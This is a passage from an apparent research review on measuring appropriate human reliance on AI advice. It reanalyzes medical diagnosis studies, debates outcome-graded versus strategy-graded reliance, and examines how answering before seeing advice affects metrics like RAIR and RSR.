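Reporting the average change in confidence separately for right and wrong answers that the AI confirmed would be more informative. If confidence rises equally for both, the AI has made people surer without helping them know when they are right.

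### Four studies of medical diagnosis

Campagner and colleagues applied the indices to four two-stage experiments. Doctors looked for bleeding or inflammation in endoscopy videos, spinal fractures in X-rays, abnormal heart rhythms in electrocardiograms (ECGs), and knee injuries in MRI scans. The researchers mostly simulated the AI, which let them set its accuracy. The samples add up to 314 clinicians and about 14,000 decisions, slightly fewer than the paper's totals. Six in seven of those decisions involved endoscopy videos.

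| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

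The X-ray and MRI columns are the strongest evidence for looking beyond agreement. Final agreement was almost the same, at 72% and 71%, but self-anchoring bias was 0.20 in one and 6.94 in the other. Because self-anchoring bias is close to (1 − RAIR)/RAIR, these values imply that the orthopedists accepted roughly 83% of the AI's corrections (their RAIR) and the radiologists roughly 13%. RAIR would have shown the same contrast in a more familiar unit.

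Campagner and colleagues recommend a campaign to make the radiologists more aware of what the technology can do, arguing that it takes only 19 AI-supported readings to avoid one error. That figure looks far too optimistic. The radiologists were initially wrong on 21% of the scans, and the paper's odds ratio for errors without and with the AI (1.06) implies that this fell to about 20%, or one error avoided per 100 scans. The researchers got 19 by applying a conversion formula used in medical trials to a gain measured against the spread of error rates between doctors, which is much narrower than the spread of single right-or-wrong decisions.

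Another remedy does not require persuading doctors. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), report 87% accuracy on MRI scans with a procedure much like the one Berger and colleagues simulated. In this kind of procedure, a second doctor settles each disagreement between the first doctor and the AI, and neither doctor sees the AI's advice.

The overall automation bias of 0.02 for the MRI study is also doubtful. The paper splits the radiologists into four groups by expertise and by whether they saw explanations, and the groups' values range from 0.06 to 0.22. For the same study, *Calibrating Reliance* gives the logarithm of automation bias as −2.10, which corresponds to a value of 0.12 and falls within that range.

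In the ECG study, the doctors gave an initial answer, saw the AI's advice, answered again, read an explanation, and then gave a final answer. A cardiologist had written the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. Among novices, self-anchoring bias was 0.51 for the advice and 2.27 for the explanation, and Campagner and colleagues conclude that explanations made the bias worse. But novices had already changed 25% of their answers to match the AI's after seeing the advice, which brought agreement to 82%, and the explanation raised it only to 86%. The 2.27 seems to cover only the change from the second answer to the final one. By then, the novices who were easily convinced had accepted their corrections, so most of the remaining mistakes were by people who had already rejected the advice once. Self-anchoring would look worse at this stage even if the explanations had helped.

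The same novices had an automation bias of 0.62 after seeing the advice. The paper counts this as no evidence of the bias, although it means they gave up nearly four in ten of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

In the X-ray study, the less confident doctors sometimes abandoned right answers that the AI had confirmed, an outcome that RAIR and RSR leave out. This was partly why they became slightly less accurate after seeing the advice, while the more confident doctors improved. Yet the less confident doctors had the higher appropriate reliance score, at 0.53 against 0.43. The study had only seven doctors and 12 images, too few to conclude much about doctors in general, but the score is a poor guide to appropriate reliance if it can rank a group that got worse above one that improved.

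### Rating AI systems by the score

*Calibrating Reliance*, presented at the AAAI conference on AI, reanalyzes the four studies as six data sets and proposes the appropriate reliance score as a tool for developers, hospitals and regulators. The paper rates scores of at least 0.6 as excellent and scores below 0.2 as insufficient, with four grades in between. The pooled score was 0.28, which falls in the "poor" grade.

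The table gives the switch rate, which the paper calls deference, and approximate rates converted from the published bias indices.

| Data set | Switch rate | Corrections accepted (RAIR) | Right answers given up (1 − RSR) | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 13% | 14% | 11% | 0.27 |
| X-ray | 44% | 79% | 12% | 0.39 |
| ECG | 32% | 45% | 18% | 0.17 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 30% | 40% | 17% | 0.30 |
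| Endoscopy, inflammation | 26% | 33% | 15% | 0.26 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 27% | 31% | 23% | 0.35 |

The ECG doctors have the lowest score but the second-largest gap (27 points) between the corrections they accepted and the right answers they gave up. The colitis data have the second-highest score and a gap of only eight points.

Missing data are probably part of the explanation. The ECG score is 0.17 here, "insufficient", but 0.52 in the paper by Campagner and colleagues, which would be "very good". *Calibrating Reliance* reports confidence for only five of the six data sets, apparently all but the ECG one. The published rates imply that the AI confirmed about 69% of the ECG doctors' initial answers. Counting none of those as appropriate reliance gives about 0.17, and counting half of them gives about 0.52. If that is what happened, the same doctors got either the lowest grade or the second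 highest depending on how the missing data were filled in.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini conclude that disuse, the rejection of correct advice, is more common and more consequential than misuse, the acceptance of wrong advice. The doctors rejected about two thirds of the corrections and gave up less than a fifth of their right answers. But this kind of pattern appears whenever people switch less than half the time. Someone who switched at random in 28% of disagreements, the pooled rate in these studies, would have a self-anchoring bias of about 2.6 and an automation bias of about 0.4.

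The doctors did better than they would have by switching at random. On average they accepted 33% of corrections and gave up 18% of right answers, close to the 34% and 20% that Berger and colleagues found across their ten data sets. (The pooled biases in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table and would make the rates about 36% and 14%.) Accuracy rose by 3.5 points. It rose even in the X-ray and colitis data, where the AI was less accurate than the average doctor and random switching would have lowered accuracy.

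Confidence rose by an average of 2.8 points on a scale converted to 0–100. The paper treats this as a sign of satisfaction with the AI, but the average combines right and wrong answers, so some of the rise may be greater confidence in wrong answers.

The two bias indices can still describe an experiment well when used together. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) varied how confident the AI appeared. People accepted more advice, including wrong advice, when the AI expressed high confidence, and rejected more correct advice when it expressed low confidence. The low-confidence AI would have looked safer on an index of automation bias alone, and the high-confidence AI better on an index of self-anchoring alone.

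## Whether following wrong advice is always a mistake

The overreliance rate, RSR and the automation bias index all count it against a person when they follow wrong advice. The researcher knows that the advice was wrong, but the person did not know this when deciding. Some researchers therefore deny that the AI's correctness settles whether reliance was appropriate. Their argument goes like this:

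1. The person does not know whether the advice on a given item is right.
2. The fair way to judge a choice is by the evidence the person had when making it.
3. So following advice that was probably right is a sound choice, even if the advice proves wrong.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) illustrates the second premise with a weather forecast. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of two loan applicants with identical files. The AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, the bank officer was right to follow the AI on the applicant who repaid and wrong to follow it on the one who defaulted, although nothing in their files distinguished them.

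The second premise needs a qualification, because people can often get more evidence. A doctor who copies the AI's "no fracture" without looking at the X-ray can't use ignorance as an excuse for missing an obvious break. The objection is most convincing when looking harder would not have helped.

### An AI whose errors give no sign of themselves

Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 two-option items, a person is right on 60, and nothing about the item, the advice or the person's confidence gives any sign of when the AI is wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 54 items, only the AI on 36, only the person on 6, and neither on 4.

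| Policy in disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Never follow the AI | 0 | 1 | 60 |

Always following the AI is the best policy because the AI is right in 36 of the 42 disagreements and nobody can pick out the other six. Yet this policy has an RSR of 0 and an overreliance rate of 100%. It also meets neither the 2022 nor the 2023 definition of appropriate reliance, the first because RSR is below 0.5 and the second because its 90 right answers only equal the AI's score. Deciding by coin toss would give a higher RSR but lead to 15 more mistakes on average.

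Researchers disagree about such cases. Schemmer and colleagues cite a 2008 paper in which Wang and colleagues considered it appropriate to always rely on automation that is right 99% of the time when the person is right 50% of the time. Raees and Papangelis hold that relying on every decision of a highly accurate system is not appropriate, because the users "are merely complying with the system". If users have no way to spot the errors, that criticism is unfair to them, because they would make more mistakes by complying less. It is a better argument against having a person in that role, since someone whose best policy is to copy the AI adds nothing to its decisions.

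The best policy changes if the person knows which of their answers are guesses. Suppose they are sure of 20 answers, all of them right, and guess on the other 80 items, getting half right. The AI is wrong on two of the 20. If the person keeps their own answer on those two and follows the AI everywhere else, they get 92 items right, two more than the AI. Their RSR is still only 2/6 = 0.33, because they also gave up four right answers that were lucky guesses they had no reason to keep.

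Real experiments can resemble the first case. In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to be a mistake as a correction. Someone who followed every verdict would have been right 75% of the time on average, compared with 62% to 67% for the four groups, but would have had an overreliance rate of 100%.

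### Which errors a person can detect

Schemmer and colleagues consider a task with only random errors too simple to need their measures. They focus on tasks where a significant share of items involve systematic errors. It is unclear how well their own experiment fits that description, because people do only slightly better than chance at judging the hotel reviews it used.

Random errors can still be detectable, though. Fok and Weld describe an AI that judges whether a maze has a path to the exit and highlights the path it has found. Even if the AI fails at random, a person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Systematic errors can also be hard to detect. If a pricing AI misjudged every diesel car, a buyer who never learned the outcomes would have trouble discovering the pattern.

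Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person and an AI decide better together than either would alone only when they make the AI's answer easier to verify. Even in the maze, an explanation can only verify that a valid path exists, because a faulty path doesn't prove that there isn't one. Highlighted words in a review usually don't let people verify the answer at all. The AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

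Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that explanations allowed verification, people with explanations outperformed both the AI and unaided people. They also did so in three others, but there people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. In the remaining 21, people with explanations did not outperform both. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the tasks, which may have made the match look slightly closer than it is, but it supports the idea that the kind of task limits how many errors people can catch.

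### Grading the strategy

Fok and Weld call the usual definition, which is based on whether the AI was correct, outcome-graded reliance. They prefer a strategy-graded definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. For example, if a person has been right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, and doing so is still appropriate on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong.

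The difficulty is deciding what information the expectation should use. A camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate, but experienced photographers override it in snow. Leaving it on there is a good strategy judged by the camera's average accuracy, but a bad one judged by its accuracy in snow. Similarly, someone who knows that an AI rarely gives false alarms might accept all its alarms and check only its all-clears. A researcher who grades strategies has to decide how much the person should have known about when the AI tends to be wrong.

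Fok and Weld also object that outcome grading leaves out people's final accuracy. They imagine Avery and Blake sorting images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake is 50% accurate. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can tell from its explanations when it is right, and they accept its advice only then. Their accuracy rises to 82% and 55%, and both get nearly perfect scores under outcome grading. That seems right for a measure of reliance, since they use the advice equally well, and strategy grading would not distinguish them either. But the example is a good reason to report accuracy as well, as Fok and Weld recommend.

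### Following too often, or on the wrong items

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns strategy grading into a calculation. It treats each disagreement as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer, which the switch rate measures. The appropriate level is the probability that an ideal decision-maker would choose the AI's answer. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right, given everything visible at the time, and picks the likelier one. People over-rely if they follow the AI more often than this and under-rely if they follow it less often.

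A person can follow the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker and still do it on the wrong items. To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues add a second ideal decision-maker, who has to follow the AI as often as the real person did but can choose the best items for it. The difference between the two ideal scores is the reliance loss, the cost of following too often or too rarely. The difference between the second ideal score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, the cost of following on the wrong items. (This is a loss in score, unlike discrimination as the difference between two adoption rates.)

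In the worked case, the losses depend on whether anyone could have detected the AI's errors. The ideal score is 90 if none of the errors were detectable and 96 if all of them were, because the ideal decision-maker would then also keep the six right answers.

| Person | Right answers | Loss if no error is detectable | Loss if every error is detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 90 | None | 6 from reliance |
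| Tosses a coin | 75 | 15 from reliance | 15 from reliance, 6 from discrimination |

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0 in both columns, but relies on it perfectly in one and over-relies in the other. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that a perfect choice between the two answers could add to the better partner's score. That maximum is zero when errors are undetectable, so the table gives the undivided losses, counted in right answers.

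Their definition can also change a verdict of overreliance to one of under-reliance. The person in the running example has an overreliance rate of 70%, but switched in only 40% of the disagreements. The appropriate level would be 100% if the AI's errors were undetectable, because the AI was right more often, and 62.5% if they were all detectable. This person under-relies in both cases because 40% is below both levels.

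Guo and colleagues see a contradiction in the literature. When a team does worse than its AI, people seem to rely on the AI too little, yet the same studies often blame the loss on people accepting wrong advice. Both can be true, because a person can accept too much wrong advice and too little correct advice. But calling the problem "over-reliance" suggests that people should follow the AI less, which may make them less accurate.

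Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school admission questions from the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations didn't help because people relied on the AI too much. In every condition, people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably have achieved little.

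The size of that loss is uncertain because the main calculation again relies on hindsight. It treats the collected data as the whole truth, and each question's text is unique, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows every answer. The calculated loss therefore includes errors that no real person could have detected. Guo and colleagues describe it as an upper bound and report that their conclusions also hold when they group similar items.

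*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compares how much useful information decisions contain when the task is to spot faked videos. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value that the available information could add, people's unaided decisions 15%, and people's decisions with the AI's help 30%. People would have captured more than twice as much by copying the AI as they did by deciding with its help.

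### What participants had a chance to know

Participants can't be expected to find the best policy if the experiment doesn't give them the information they need. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions with AI, published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition.

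They give an invented example in which 500 people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. An AI predicts delays, and participants hear that it is right 80% of the time. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents for every wrong decision. One group also sees explanations and follows wrong predictions more often, so the researchers in the example conclude that explanations promote overreliance. But nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed, or exactly what the AI's stated confidence meant. Someone who followed every prediction would lose only $2 of the $10, but would have an overreliance rate of 100%.

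The hotel-review experiment has a similar gap, because participants did not know that half of the AI's advice would be wrong. Anyone who assumed that an AI offered as help is usually right could reasonably follow its advice.

The standard set by Hullman and colleagues may look too strict for tasks where people bring their own knowledge, such as judging a used car. They would address this by recording the person's own prediction and treating it as part of the available information, as Guo and colleagues do. They also accept that a randomised experiment without such a benchmark can show that an AI changed people's accuracy, though it can't show that people decided badly.

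### What the rates still establish

The objection is about blame, but the rates are useful even if no one is to blame. In the worked case, the RSR is correctly 0 because the person gave up their answer in all six cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. If these cases were patients, six people would have had a correct diagnosis without the AI. A hospital should want to know that, even if its doctors acted reasonably and the AI corrected 36 other mistakes, because it might be able to improve the AI on such cases.

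The rates are also easier to agree on because calculating them requires only the two answers, the advice, and the answer key. Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker requires estimating how likely each answer was to be right, and the result can depend on how the researcher groups the items.

Luck matters less over many decisions than in one. A person who can detect some of the AI's errors will tend to adopt correct advice more often than wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that undetectable errors lower the best attainable scores, and that the score to aim for may differ by task. Gor and colleagues call 0% the optimal rate for both over-reliance and under-reliance, but add that this requires a well-calibrated AI and discerning users. When errors are undetectable, even a discerning user can avoid over-reliance only by rejecting good advice too.

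| Claim | What it needs beyond the correctness split |
|---|---|
| People gave up 40% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. | Nothing |
| Explanations lowered that share. | Random assignment to groups |
| People followed the AI too often. | An estimate of how often an ideal decision-maker would have followed it |
| People should have caught these errors. | Evidence that the errors were detectable |
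| People decided unreasonably. | What they knew about the AI's accuracy and the cost of each kind of mistake |

Evidence that errors were detectable is probably the most practical of these to collect. A researcher could show the same items and advice to more skilled people. If they reject the wrong advice much more often than the correct advice, at least some of the errors were detectable, although perhaps not by the original participants. If they don't, a low RSR among novices is weak evidence about the novices' judgment.

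## How answering first changes reliance

RAIR, RSR and the switch rate all use the initial answer as a record of what the person would have decided without the AI. But someone who has just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from someone who sees it straight away. This would be an example of reactivity, where measuring a behaviour changes it. Reactivity could affect most of the evidence on appropriate reliance, because nearly all the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a two-stage design.

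### Why an initial answer might matter

Answering first makes people think about the item before they have an AI answer to copy. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, class it as a "cognitive forcing function", an intervention that interrupts quick, habitual reasoning at the moment of decision, as a checklist or diagnostic time-out does in medicine. They expected people who had already answered to be curious about why the AI disagreed. If so, people should get better at judging the advice, and both RAIR and RSR should rise. But the extra thought also removes easy mistakes before the advice appears, and people may hold on to the remaining mistakes more stubbornly, which would lower RAIR even if they used the advice as well as before.

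People may also anchor on their first answer, giving it too much weight. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants initially disagreed with the AI. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75), after allowing for whether each answer was right. This fits anchoring, but it doesn't show that recording an answer caused the resistance, because confident people might have resisted just as firmly without recording one.

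A wish to look consistent is different because it arises only after someone has given an answer. Changing a recorded diagnosis means admitting a mistake, if only to oneself. The interface can also discourage changes. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants who had seen the AI's message returned to a form with their initial choice already filled in, so keeping it took less effort than changing it.

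The effort of reviewing AI advice after answering could help or hurt how well people judge it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compares this second stage to an interruption, since the person has to reopen a case they had finished. Someone who finds this tiresome will skim the advice, while someone who uses the extra time to check it should judge it better.

| Effect of answering first | RAIR | RSR |
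|---|---|---|
| The person thinks the item through | Up | Up |
| The person anchors on their own answer | Down | Up |
| The person wants to look consistent | Down | Up |
| The person avoids reopening the item | Down | Up |
| The person spends extra time checking the advice | Up | Up |

All five raise RSR, but RAIR could rise or fall. The most likely exception is that people may take being asked the same question twice as a sign that their first answer was wrong, which would make them switch more and lower RSR.

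A one-stage group gives no initial answers, so researchers can compare the two designs only on final answers. If answering first mainly makes people think, agreement with correct advice should rise and agreement with wrong advice should fall. If it mainly makes them stick to their initial answers, agreement with both should fall.

### Early comparisons

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports one of the larger comparisons. Online participants estimated the risk that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss court, or that a borrower would default on a loan. Each participant judged 40 people. Some saw an algorithm's estimate at once, some gave their own estimate first and then revised it after seeing the algorithm's, and some never saw the algorithm's estimate. Each estimate scored 1 minus its squared error, so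 a perfect estimate scored 1.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Saw its estimate at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Answered first: initial estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Answered first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate gave more accurate final answers than those who saw it immediately. The difference was statistically significant but tiny for both defendants (0.03 standard deviations, 186 people versus 200) and borrowers (0.05 standard deviations, 131 versus 124). Answering first did not detectably help people rely more on the algorithm when its estimates were better.

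Buçinca and colleagues found a larger effect across three "forcing" designs that delayed the AI's suggestion, only one of which had people answer first. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two other designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Of the forcing designs, one asked for an initial answer, one made people wait 30 seconds, and one showed the suggestion only on request.

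When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the immediate designs and 48% with the forcing designs (d = 0.36). Overall accuracy in finding the right ingredient was almost the same, at 56% and 57%. These averages imply that agreement with correct advice also fell, from roughly 72% to 67%. The much larger fall for wrong advice suggests that the forcing designs did more than make people less willing to follow advice in general. But the published comparison pools all three forcing designs, so it can't establish how much of the benefit came from answering first. The three did not differ significantly from one another, but with fewer than 50 people per design on average, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

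Fogliato and colleagues studied professionals and varied only when they saw the AI's advice. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessments with the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when the advice came with the image and on 89% when it came after the provisional diagnosis (p = 0.04, one-sided).

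That two-point difference may understate the effect of answering first, because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and they revised about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. Almost all of their 89% final agreement therefore came from initial diagnoses that already matched the AI's. If the other group would have disagreed with the AI about as often on their own, they must have adopted its assessment in roughly a fifth of those disagreements. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures and two small groups, but it suggests that answering first may have reduced how often radiologists switched to the AI's assessment by three quarters.

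For the findings on which experts usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was correct. Each finding had only two options, so agreement with the AI can be calculated directly from accuracy.

| | Agreement with correct advice | Agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | 96% | 38% |
| Answered first | 94% | 34% |

Both rates fell when radiologists answered first, as they would if people were sticking to their answers. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that immediate advice made people agree with the AI more whether or not it was accurate. The figures also allow a more favorable reading of immediate advice. The radiologists who answered first changed their answers so little that these can stand in for unaided ones. By that standard, immediate advice corrected about a third of the mistakes people would have made when the AI was right (2 of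 6 points), and led them to give up about 6% of their right answers when it was wrong (4 of 66). This would mean that answering first mostly blocked good corrections, but it is only a possibility, because the margins of error are as large as the estimates.

The two groups averaged about the same time per image (189 and 191 seconds). The radiologists who answered first often spent little time on the AI's assessments and found them useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Answering first seems to have changed their reliance more because reopening a case takes effort than because they thought more deeply. Whether the advice came before or after their answer made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked carefully either way.

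### Newer trials with physicians and language models

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025), physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. Those who received AI advice after an initial diagnosis performed best, followed by those who received it with the clinical information, then those who received none. Physicians who diagnosed first were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and benefited more from good advice that contradicted them. The researchers attribute this to more thorough processing of the clinical information and closer engagement with the AI's reasoning. By this account, answering first raises both RAIR and RSR. However, thinking aloud may discourage people from skipping the second stage, so the result may not carry over to physicians who work in silence.

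*The Devil's Advocate* reports a crossover experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists (specialists in rehabilitation medicine) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Answering first helped on cases of medium difficulty but could worsen performance on hard ones. The proposed reason is that senior doctors resist advice that contradicts an answer they have already given, because it threatens their professional identity. Immediate advice caused less resistance but risked automation bias on simpler cases.

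With language models, whether the person or the AI answers first can affect the AI's advice as well as the person's judgement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 US physicians. In one group, 27 physicians read the model's analysis of a case before giving their own. In the other, 43 answered first and then consulted the model. In both groups, the model also compared its analysis with the physician's and invited discussion.

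Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference of 3.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The two groups did not receive the same advice, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Yin, Ngiam and colleagues. Physicians who answered first were supposed to paste their answers into the conversation, and the model tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI did.

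When the AI repeats a person's mistake, it also changes which items the measures include. Suppose a model would have given the correct diagnosis on its own, but repeats a physician's wrong diagnosis after being shown it. The item moves from "only the AI right" to "neither right" and drops out of RAIR, so the score doesn't reflect the model's failure to help.

After consulting the AI, the physicians in this trial who had answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The radiologists' near-total refusal to change is therefore not typical of medical experts. The radiologists had to review 33 small judgments per image, while the physicians discussed a whole case with a system that commented on their reasoning.

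Experiments with lay participants disagree as well. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which the order made no detectable difference. In tasks without a right answer, AI output seems to influence people more when they see it early. *Timing Matters* (2025) found that writers who used a language model before developing their own ideas ended up with ideas closer to the model's than those who used it afterwards. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews often didn't change the opinions of people who had already read the reviews, and that people agreed with the summaries more when they read them first.

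When researchers split their results by whether the AI was correct, people who answered before seeing its advice, or whose advice was delayed in another way, followed wrong advice less often. The results for correct advice conflict. This could be due to differences in whether participants thought aloud, how much effort it took to revise an answer, or how difficult the cases were, but no experiment has varied all three together.

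### Initial answers that contain earlier advice

Even if answering first had no effect on how people treat advice, a second problem would remain, because their initial answers are not independent of the AI. A person answers item 30 before seeing the AI's advice on it, but after seeing its advice on the previous 29 items.

In Green and Chen's study, people who answered first made their initial estimates without help, yet these were more accurate than the estimates of people who never saw the algorithm (0.772 against 0.750 for defendants, and 0.799 against 0.757 for borrowers). They were almost as accurate as those of people who saw the algorithm's estimate at once. Extra effort from the start probably doesn't explain this, because for borrowers the improvement came suddenly after the first item. Such a quick gain suggests that people learned something simple, such as how high the algorithm's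 estimates usually were, rather than how to read a loan application.

Comparing initial and final estimates would therefore miss most of the benefit. For defendants, people's final estimates were 0.032 better than those of people who never saw the algorithm, but they were only 0.010 better than their own initial estimates. About two thirds of the improvement was already present in the initial estimates for defendants, and three quarters was for borrowers.

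People can learn an AI's mistakes in the same way. In three experiments, Vicente and Matute (2023, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*) found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after its help ended. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people could do the task well alone, and the AI's errors were noticeable. The same paper cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions shifted after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently because they had unintentionally worked out its criteria.

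Learning the AI's mistakes can make a person's RSR look better. In the running example, the person switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one on six items. Suppose instead that they had learned the AI's mistake before reaching five of those items, and so answered those five wrong before seeing any advice.

| | No carry-over | Five mistakes learned earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Items where only the person is initially right | 15 | 10 |
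| Right answers kept | 9 | 9 |
| RSR | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Initial accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Final accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Apparent gain from advice | 4 points | 9 points |

The final answers are identical, and the AI has influenced the person at least as much. But RSR rises by half and the advice appears more than twice as helpful, because five of the mistakes now look like the person's own. The overreliance rate stays at 70%, though it can't be used to distinguish these five items from those where the person and the AI just happened to give the same answer.

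Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give names to the parts of this process. They compare what would happen at a given decision under different histories:

- The immediate effect is the change when someone gets advice for the first time.
- The habituation effect is the further change when they have also had advice on every earlier decision.
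- The global effect is the sum of these two, the difference between always and never having advice.
- The skilling effect is the difference between deciding alone after earlier advice and deciding alone without ever having had any.

A skilling effect is positive when people learn something useful and negative when they lose skill or pick up errors. In Green and Chen's experiment, the gap between initial estimates and those of the never-advised group was 0.022 for defendants and 0.042 for borrowers. This gap is only close to a skilling effect because people who answered first knew that advice was coming. Few studies could estimate such an effect. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

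### Comparing interfaces and predicting workplaces

Many two-stage studies compare how well people rely on AI with two different interfaces. Both groups answer first, so reactivity alone does not make the comparison unfair. Suppose that with immediate advice, people using either interface would adopt 60% of correct contrary advice, but would adopt 40% of wrong contrary advice with interface A and only 20% with interface B. If answering first halves every rate, the measured rates are 30% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice with A, and 30% and 10% with B. The results still correctly show that B is better, but its advantage in discrimination is 10 points instead of 20.

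The comparison fails if answering first affects the two interfaces differently, which is likely when one of them works in the same way as answering first. For example, a message that prompts people to think before accepting advice may help a lot when they see the advice immediately but very little when they have already worked out an answer, so a two-stage study would underestimate its benefit. Conversely, an explanation may seem to raise RAIR because it overcomes people's attachment to a recorded answer. The highlighted words in hotel reviews might have worked this way, in which case they would help less where nobody records an answer first.

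Applying the rates themselves to a workplace is riskier. If a hospital's software shows the AI's finding as soon as the X-ray opens, its doctors have no initial answer to defend. The RSR from a two-stage study is probably too optimistic for that hospital, since almost every likely effect of answering first raises it. The hospital should treat the study's harmful switch rate as a minimum. RAIR could be too high or too low. In the radiologists' two-stage results, the AI changed about 5% of the diagnoses that differed from its own, but the rate with immediate advice was perhaps four times as high.

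The two-stage rates suit a workplace that also asks for an initial answer, such as a clinic where the AI is a second reader. Even there, a one-hour study can't measure what doctors have learned from the AI after a year.

### Partial remedies

The most direct check is to add a group that sees the same advice without answering first, then compare the two groups' final answers separately for correct and wrong advice. If the groups agree with correct advice at the same rate, and likewise with wrong advice, answering first probably changed little on average. This check requires more participants, and the groups must be large because people's own answers often match the advice, which hides most of any difference in switching.

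A less demanding option is to ask for initial answers on a random subset of items and show the advice immediately on the rest. The researcher can calculate RAIR and RSR from the subset, then compare final answers between the two kinds of item to see whether asking made a difference. In the running example, asking on half the items would leave only about 12 items for RAIR and seven or eight for RSR. People who often have to answer first may also start forming an answer on every item, which would make the two kinds of item look alike even if answering first had a large effect.

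Wang and Baiocchi describe the same weakness in trials that randomise the advice itself from one decision to the next. People make the unaided decisions just after getting help with others, so the comparison is biased if that help changes their behaviour. They recommend assigning people instead, so that some always get advice, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. The people who never get advice are especially useful for a two-stage study, because their answers to later items show what initial answers would look like without carry-over. A study that can't include this group can at least vary the item order between participants and report RAIR and RSR separately for early and late items, although practice or fatigue could also cause a difference between the two.

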